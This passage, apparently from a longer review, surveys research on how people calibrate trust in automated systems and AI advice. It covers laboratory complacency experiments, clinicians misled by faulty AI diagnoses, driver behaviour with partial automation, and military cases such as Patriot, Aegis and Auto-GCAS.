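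If warmth makes a model less accurate, that could matter more than how warmth affects the user. Suppose a neutral model gets 10 in 100 answers wrong and a user accepts 6 of those. If a warmer version gets 25 wrong and she accepts the same share, she accepts 15 errors. If warmth also raises her acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 70%, she accepts 17 or 18. Most of the increase in this example comes from the model's additional errors, which an experiment would miss if it kept the answers the same for both chatbots. Her record with the neutral version would also no longer be a guide to the warmer one.

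### Friendliness and attachment

Both of Yazan and colleagues' experiments took most people less than half an hour, so they measured reactions to a friendly manner rather than attachment, which usually grows over weeks or months. Users also see how well the chatbot works during that time, so a correlation between fondness and trust among long-term users would be hard to interpret. People may trust an assistant because they are fond of it, or they may be fond of it because it has served them well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to warm and plain versions of the same assistant, keep the answers equally accurate and follow everyone for months. They could then test attachment with a decision much closer to those operators face than hitting a toy with a mallet, by offering a better replacement and seeing who turned it down.

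Fondness for an assistant and belief in its competence may also have opposite effects on its influence. *Personalized to Persuade* measured the two separately, as emotional trust and competent trust. Among people with equal competent trust, those with more emotional trust changed their confidence in the experts less after hearing the assistant's arguments. Only competent trust predicted whether people followed the assistant in their budget decision. Participants answered the trust questions after deciding, so their decisions may have affected their answers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that warm feelings simply make people follow an AI system's suggestions.

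Attachment can lead people to watch a machine more closely. This may have happened with the Roomba owners, who knew their machines' faults well and put up with them. An operator who felt the same way about an AI agent might notice more of its errors than a colleague would but report fewer of them.

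## Experiments on repeated use, failures and training

Repeated use is easier to study in a laboratory than attachment. Experimenters can give people an unfamiliar machine, let it work well for an hour or two and then make it fail. Because they know when it failed, they can count the failures each person missed. This measures calibration more directly than most work on building or human-likeness does. But the exposure is short, and participants have little reason to care about the machine.

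### Failures that busy people miss

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

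After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught these malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The malfunctions were evidently easy to see, so people who missed them had probably been attending to the steering and the fuel. Some of these people had a routine that missed malfunctions relatively often, so it is unlikely that they all simply believed it was nearly perfect.

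Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. It is harder to show that people checked the gauges less than they should have, since every glance took time away from flying.

People can check too little even without competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found automation bias in people who had just one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was complicated to verify. The programmer who needs ten minutes to read a database script is in much the same position, even if she has nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

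In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on incorrect alerts. Interruptions and harder tasks affected neither kind of error. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. A person who relies on such software may do much better overall than one who works alone, but still miss errors she would have caught without it.

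### Does professional skill help?

Faulty automated advice can mislead pilots even though they are trained to cross-check their instruments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended actions.

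Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced. Years of flying bring both skill and familiarity with cockpit automation, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

Skill seems to help more in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

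| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. But the system's first ten suggestions had all been correct, which was misleading. If it had been wrong 30% of the time from the start, as it was later, the chance of ten correct suggestions in a row would have been under 3%. The radiologists therefore had good reason to think the system was more accurate than it turned out to be, though they could still have checked its suggestions against the images.

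*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment on breast imaging, suggests a larger benefit from training. The odds of showing automation bias were 0.09 times as high for more advanced residents as for less advanced ones. If the less advanced residents followed wrong advice half the time, the more advanced ones would have followed it about 8% of the time. The experiment had only 20 residents, who judged written descriptions instead of images, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

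In both cases the experience that helped was with mammograms or patients rather than with the AI, much as skill in Python helped in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey's group used a task that let them determine how much checking was enough. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis. Before accepting it, participants could call up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm, and the computer recorded which readings participants opened.

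In their first experiment, 56 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid or with no aid. The aids made people faster and reduced their workload. Over time, people opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened more than 90% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Someone who only counted clicks could have mistaken this for growing complacency, when most of the change was people learning which checks mattered.

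The one exception was a version of the aid that also carried out the repair once the operator approved it, as a coding agent does. People who used it tended to skip the most laborious checks, which required them to change something in the system and see how it responded.

Then the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the students working without an aid, 92.9% identified the same fault correctly. But 18 of those with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The readings plainly contradicted the aid, and the students had been well trained to interpret them.

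Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens observed something similar in 2007, when pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

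In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

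Habit can make oversight difficult to measure from logs. If a programmer opens every file before approving it, her records look exemplary, but she may be opening the files out of habit.

### How trust and checking change after a failure

The same 88 students also show how a failure affects trust. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and others saw 20, which took about two hours. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end.

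In the two-hour groups, trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among students who saw a failure at the start, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure, which fits the tally model, where failures tend to weigh more than successes. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

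Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and the gap didn't close as their trust recovered. Anyone who had only asked these students about their trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, when they were still checking more thoroughly than the others.

The early failure also seems to have made students less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis:

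| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from the students who had seen the early failure only five diagnoses before. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups accepted the wrong diagnosis at almost the same rate. The numbers are too small to establish that the benefit fades, but they are also only weak evidence that it lasts.

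The table also shows that students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and no failure were, if anything, less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis than students who had seen five. This is evidence against the simple idea that a longer run of success makes people more careless, though the students who had seen 20 had also had more practice at reading the display.

Researchers often miss such changes because they measure trust only once. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that studies have linked more than two dozen factors to trust at a single moment, but few have followed how trust grows or decays. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) recommends averaging trust over the whole period of use. If someone rates her trust at 8 after each of 19 jobs and at 4 after a failure on the twentieth, her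 average of 7.8 describes her time with the machine much better than her final rating does.

Yang and colleagues also found that this overall trust changes with repeated use and eventually settles. Settled trust may still be inaccurate, for example if frequent false alarms have taught people to ignore the system (the "cry wolf" effect). Yang and colleagues found that making the system more transparent may reduce this effect.

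### The emergency robot

People sometimes keep relying on a machine they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had each participant interact with a guide robot in an ordinary task. They then set off a fire alarm, filled the corridor with artificial smoke and watched whether the participant followed the robot. All 26 did, although half had just seen it guide people badly. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, 2016) that the team had thought some people would trust the robot, "but we didn't expect 100 percent of people would."

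This is striking evidence about reliance, but weaker evidence about how experience affects trust. Since everyone followed the robot, the experiment couldn't show whether the robot's earlier mistakes had made people more doubtful. The group that had seen those mistakes was also small. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, it remains plausible that up to a fifth of people in general would refuse.

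The participants may also have had sensible reasons. They might have supposed that a robot that was poor at ordinary guiding would be better in the emergencies it was designed for, or that a university wouldn't let a robot lead them into a real fire. In the smoky corridor they had little time and no readings to consult, so they could only follow the robot or leave it, whereas Manzey's students could respond to a failure by checking more.

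Later work on evacuation has not settled the matter. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that some studies find that a robot's performance raises or lowers trust, while others find that people quickly overtrust automated systems. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. Wagner had also worked on the 2016 experiment, so this conclusion is not independent.

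Robinette's team concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. No robot can meet the first condition. The second helps only with malfunctions the robot can detect, which excludes cases where it assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate of its location.

### Practising with failures

If experiencing a failure makes people check more, trainers could expose them to one early. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with the life-support simulation. During practice, they gave some trainees wrong diagnoses and only told the others that the aid could fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey write in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more while the alarm was silent.

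The benefit for errors was less clear. Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of all participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five of the 24 people, too few for a good estimate of how much the practice helped.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then ran the reverse experiment with 23 students. The aid's diagnoses in training were always right, but for some trainees its alarm missed two of ten faults. The researchers made trainees record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how many they had detected, so that nobody could overlook the failures. The other trainees again received only a warning.

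In the test, trainees who had experienced missed alarms checked the system more often while the alarm was silent than those who had only been warned about them, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. When the alarm first failed, 18.2% of the experienced group missed the fault, compared with 80% of the warned group. The second time, the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%. The warned group had learned nearly as much from a single failure during the test as the other group had from training. Practice with missed alarms is still worthwhile if the first one on the job could be disastrous.

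But it did not reduce the other kind of error. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Students who caught the mistake had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues take this as a sign that operators can tell a machine's functions apart and trust each one separately. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust was specific. That is usually a virtue, but here it meant that evidence of one weakness didn't lead anyone to look for another. A programmer who has learned from several crashes to test whether her agent's scripts run may be no better at noticing a script that runs without errors but deletes the wrong records.

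Merely warning people seems to do less. In one experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people sorted images of dark and light cells. An AI system gave wrong recommendations for images with 60% dark cells. People with the AI misclassified 32% of these images if the researchers had warned them that it could make mistakes, and 35% if not. People without the AI misclassified 4%.

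The warning had a larger effect in a second phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias. People who had been warned misclassified 15% of the images that were 60% dark, compared with 24% for people who had not been warned. A warning may do more to keep people from learning a machine's mistakes than to stop them from following its advice at the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a similar limit with chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong AI advice even when the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

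### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much longer course protects doctors from bad advice. The 44 participants were physicians practising in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

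Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with faulty ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

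These averages understate the effect because the advice contained no errors in half of the second group's cases. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice.

The trial is good evidence that errors in AI advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Some physicians in the first group may have needed the correct advice to reach the right answer, and the second group would have lacked that help even if they had ignored every error.

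Students may need such practice even more. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained the most.

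Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. But the students were rating how much the AI influenced them, and it had influenced both groups, so even a student who knew it had misled her could have given it a high rating. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence of a problem, though a single case cannot show whether they trusted the AI too much in general.

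The exercise also had no group without the lecture, so it doesn't show whether the lecture worked. Some medical authors recommend going further. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), for example, proposes training clinicians in simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. The life-support experiments make this a reasonable idea if the simulations include many kinds of error, but give less reason to expect that practice with one kind would help with the others.

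### What experience has to contain

Experience helped people most when they could see that the machine had failed. Bahner's trainees learned about missed alarms from a record they kept themselves and from a researcher who corrected that record within minutes. Feedback was also the deciding factor in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

When an AI's errors are hard to see, people are poor at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode about 39% of the AI's wrong recommendations but also 28% of its right ones. A radiologist may be in an even worse position, because a cancer she misses might not be found until the patient's next scan.

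The range of cases matters too, since people applied what they had learned only to the function they had seen fail. An operator who met only the same three faults in years of working with an agent would be very good at catching those, but not necessarily others.

It is less obvious whether the machine's reliability should stay constant. Constant reliability makes an operator's record a better guide to how reliable the machine is, but people in the flight simulation caught more failures when reliability kept changing. They may have watched the routine more closely because they were less sure how good it was. An operator can know a system's error rate and still miss an error when it occurs, and a change that helps her estimate the rate may make her worse at noticing errors, or the reverse.

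All of these findings come from people who had used the automation only briefly. Parasuraman's participants spent two hours with it, and Manzey's most experienced students saw 22 diagnoses. A programmer who approves 20 actions a day would pass 22 on her second day and reach about 2,500 in six months. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress effects that take months or years to develop at work into a few hours, and that it is difficult to assess how this affected the strength of those effects.

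The error could go in either direction. In the flight simulation, inattention appeared after only about 20 minutes, and months of smooth operation could deepen it. But months of use also give people time to meet more kinds of failure, and Manzey's students changed their checking after just one failure. The students also knew they were in an experiment and had been told in training to check the aid, which probably kept them more alert than they would be in everyday work. None of them had configured the aid or had to keep using it afterwards.

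## Field studies of pilots, drivers and air-defence crews

Fighter pilots, car owners and missile crews use the same automated system for months or years, far longer than any laboratory session, and have much more to lose if it fails. Researchers cannot plant faults in a missile battery at war, so field studies seldom show how many errors an attentive operator would have caught. They do show how people behave after long exposure to a system, and how much that behaviour depends on what the system shows them.

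### A safety system that most pilots never need

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they don't realise how close the ground is. Lyons, Ho and colleagues call this a significant cause of death in military aviation, and Hickey, in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, names ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 losses. In 2014 the US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, on its active-duty F-16s. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control and pulls up without any input from the pilot.

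ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by a society of air-safety investigators, traces the development of Auto-GCAS back to 1983 or earlier and describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. The pilots knew the F-16 very well but had little or no experience of the system. Their resistance may have been disuse, but an early version that took the controls at the wrong moment could have been more dangerous than no system. The slides attribute the later growth of trust partly to repeated redesign, so the pilots who accepted Auto-GCAS were judging a different version from the one earlier pilots had rejected.

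According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided unwanted activations, whether it pulled up as a pilot would, and whether training had demonstrated its reliability. An invented example shows why unwanted activations matter so much. If one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system, and the system activated needlessly on one flight in 2,000, a pilot who made 2,000 flights would expect one unwanted activation and have only a 2% chance of being saved by the system.

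If pilots relied only on their own experience, most would conclude that the system was a nuisance. They would be wrong if its unwanted activations were harmless, but if one in 50 caused a crash, the system would destroy as many aircraft as it saved. Reducing unwanted activations makes the system both safer and easier to trust.

Pilots learn about saves mainly from other people. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports the first save, in which the system was credited with keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four confirmed saves. A confirmed save is strong evidence because the system acted when the pilot had not. But a list of saves doesn't show how often the system acts needlessly or fails to act. A pilot who hears about the Syrian save from five colleagues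 also has evidence of only one save.

Researchers followed pilots' opinions of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) as it moved from testing into service. Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined the basis of operational pilots' trust, and Hickey analysed a survey of 142 operational pilots taken shortly after the system was introduced. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported the first year of a longer interview study in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*.

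Interviews and surveys are good ways to find out why pilots accept Auto-GCAS, but they are weak evidence about overtrust. A pilot who trusted the system too much might fly lower or pull out of a dive later, and saying so would mean admitting to bad flying. The researchers' aims also matter. Joseph Lyons told Wright-Patterson that the team hoped to reduce whatever undermines trust calibration, but the article also describes the researchers as working to improve trust. These goals coincide only while pilots trust the system too little. After decades of resistance, it was reasonable to assume that they did, but that assumption becomes less safe as more saves are publicised.

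### A month with a car that steers itself

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have lent people cars fitted with cameras to study how drivers adapt to the automation.

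Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups. The table shows how much of their highway time with Pilot Assist drivers spent on distracting activities, such as eating, grooming or using a phone, and how much with both hands off the wheel:

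| Group | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The best-known result from this research is the rise in hands-off driving in group A. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS wrote that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, the odds of hands-off driving were about 17 times those when driving without automation, and 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

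Both figures rest on little data. The ten drivers in group A together used Pilot Assist for only about one hour of the analysed driving in the last two weeks. They had their hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of that hour, in about 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds each, and one or two drivers could have accounted for most of that time. Group B drivers almost never took their hands off the wheel throughout the study.

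The rise in distraction is more consistent, since it occurred in both groups of drivers who started out attentive. But group A's distraction without automation also rose, from 12.1% of the time to 16.8%, so some of the change may have come from getting used to a borrowed car full of cameras. By the end, these drivers were only slightly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have been unusually careful with an unfamiliar system and then gone back to their normal habits. That explanation doesn't fit group B, whose distraction without automation fell to 9.6% while their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled.

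Changes in who used the system could also have affected the averages. Drivers used automation less in the second half of the month, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that some had tried it cautiously and decided against it. Suppose half of a group are careful drivers, distracted 5% of the time when using the system, and the other half are bold drivers, distracted 20% of the time. If both halves use the system equally, the average is 12.5%. If the careful drivers then stop using it, the average rises to 20%, even though no driver is more distracted than before.

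Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, twice as much as when driving without automation. By then, Volvo had updated the steering software and the warnings, and the researchers had started recruiting people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week. They had also changed the training. Earlier drivers had heard mostly about where the system was meant to work and what it couldn't do, while group C heard about its benefits. Any of these changes could have made the drivers bolder.

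Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that group C may have relaxed sooner because they drove so much on roads where the system performs well. If so, they were partly responding to good evidence that the system is more dependable there. They would still have been relying on it too much if they couldn't have reacted in time to a rare failure.

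### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Drivers can also become very familiar with the part of the system that monitors them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Autopilot checked for a driver's hands by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

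Between the first week and the fourth, reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. They had also become less engaged, and the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel in the periods around ordinary reminders rose by 33 percentage points.

These drivers had formed accurate expectations about the monitor, which gave them feedback every three or four miles, but this taught them nothing about when Autopilot would fail to detect an obstacle. The escalated warnings alone are therefore poor evidence that the drivers had become safer. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will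 do that.

The researchers coded behaviour only around the reminders, so the 33-point rise may not apply to the rest of the driving. Drivers also differed a great deal, with one of the 14 accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### What regular users believe

IIHS's 2022 survey covered about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). Among them, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. None of the three systems could drive safely without supervision, so these answers are direct evidence that many experienced users misunderstood what their cars could do.

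The survey results are weaker evidence that experience caused the misunderstanding, because the survey had no comparison group of new owners and people who distrusted the systems would not have become regular users. Differences between the brands are also hard to interpret. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, but most of its owners were also men over 50. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) warns that the results may not generalise because the owner populations differ.

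People who use a system regularly can still be wrong about behavior they could easily test. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some owners had systems that kept steering when the driver made a small adjustment within the lane, while others had systems that stopped steering. Most owners in both groups believed that theirs kept steering.

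Yet their reported habits matched their systems' actual design. When owners watched a video of a pickup truck swerving ahead, those whose systems allowed shared steering were more willing to take the wheel and 48% less likely than the other owners to choose to keep driving hands-free. Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to switch the system back on. Experience could have shaped what these owners would do without correcting what they believed, although the survey asked about imagined situations and the owners had chosen different cars.

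Knowing the rules doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University report, quotes an email that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing Autopilot in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote. He explained that he had been absorbed in emails and calls, and said he knew this was not a recommended use.

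### Whether distracted drivers are worse off

A driver who looks away more often because the car steers well is overtrusting it only if the automation doesn't make up for the lost attention. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes. Two years later, Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, told Motor1 in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data still showed no benefit.

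These findings are consistent with drivers cancelling out the safety benefit by paying less attention, but also with the simpler explanation that lane centring never prevented many crashes. Neither finding shows that the average user is in more danger than before.

Crash investigations come closer to showing harm in particular cases. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In both, a car using the system failed to stop for stationary vehicles. In one of the crashes, in Philadelphia, the NTSB also blamed alcohol and probable phone use. Investigators see only the trips that ended in a crash. To estimate how much overreliance raises the risk, they would also need to know how many equally inattentive drivers got home safely.

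### Patriot crews in 2003

Air-defence crews have a harder problem, because they may train for years without a real engagement. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and fires missiles at threats. In automatic mode, it can fire without human action, although an operator can stop it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out targets and an operator decides whether to engage them.

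Kahn and her co-authors describe three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so it is little evidence of whether Patriot crews trusted their own system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had approved the engagement, but this did not prevent the error.

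The Army had encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." They quote a researcher who called this an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, has also described unexamined trust in automatic operation.

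There was good reason to prefer automatic operation against ballistic missiles, because crews have very little time to respond. It is also hard to say how much the crews were to blame. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the software, displays and operating procedures, as well as the way the Army used the system.

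Drills could have misled even a crew that paid close attention to the system's record. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system recognises every enemy missile but mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a threat. In an exercise with ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft, almost every warning will be correct. In a war with ten missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, the same system will give about ten correct warnings and ten false ones. A crew that had learned from exercises to believe every warning would then be wrong about half the time, although the system's accuracy had not changed. Crews would learn to trust the system too much from any exercise with too few friendly aircraft.

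### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

The Navy's Aegis system has functions very similar to Patriot's and can also fire on its own. But Kahn and colleagues describe a different practice, in which several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, even when the system could do it automatically. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

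This scepticism does not imply caution about firing. The manual also told sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could get no correct response from it. An operator who doubts a machine's answer must still act on some other basis, which may be worse.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly. It had identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

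The crew in effect rejected correct output from Aegis, the opposite of what happened with Patriot. Kahn and colleagues present the case as a warning that people trained to be sceptical can still misjudge how far to trust a system. But the crew may never have consciously distrusted Aegis. They seem not to have recognised what it was showing them, like the laboratory participants who opened the right readings but missed what they showed. The 1991 manual can't explain the crew's behaviour, because it appeared three years after the incident.

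Two cases are also too few to show which service had the better policy. The *Vincennes* shootdown killed many more people than the Patriot errors, but that was because the target was an airliner. A fair comparison would need the number of contacts each service identified correctly, including attacks it stopped and friendly aircraft it left alone.

### How the feedback differed

What these operators learned about a machine depended more on which of its successes and failures they could observe than on how long they had used it. An F-16 pilot might fly for years without needing Auto-GCAS, but a single save is memorable and informative, and news of it can reach everyone who flies the aircraft. Such saves provide little data, but they test the system in exactly the situation it was built for.

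A driver gets a much longer record that contains less information. After 30,000 miles without a crash, the rule surgeons use for complications they have never seen would put the highest plausible crash rate at about one in 10,000 miles, which would be terrible for a human driver. Worse, every uneventful mile spent looking at a phone seems to show that looking away is safe. Many owners in the 2022 survey had experienced failures that forced them to take over suddenly. Drivers could learn a good deal from these failures if they noticed what caused them, but will learn little if they treat each one as an isolated surprise.

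Patriot crews had almost no real engagements to learn from. They had drills, which rewarded speed, and the system's reputation from a war 12 years earlier. *Vincennes* sailors also had little combat experience with their new system. Years of practice at a console can make people quick and confident without giving them any evidence about the conditions in which they will have to use the system.

### Familiarity without ownership

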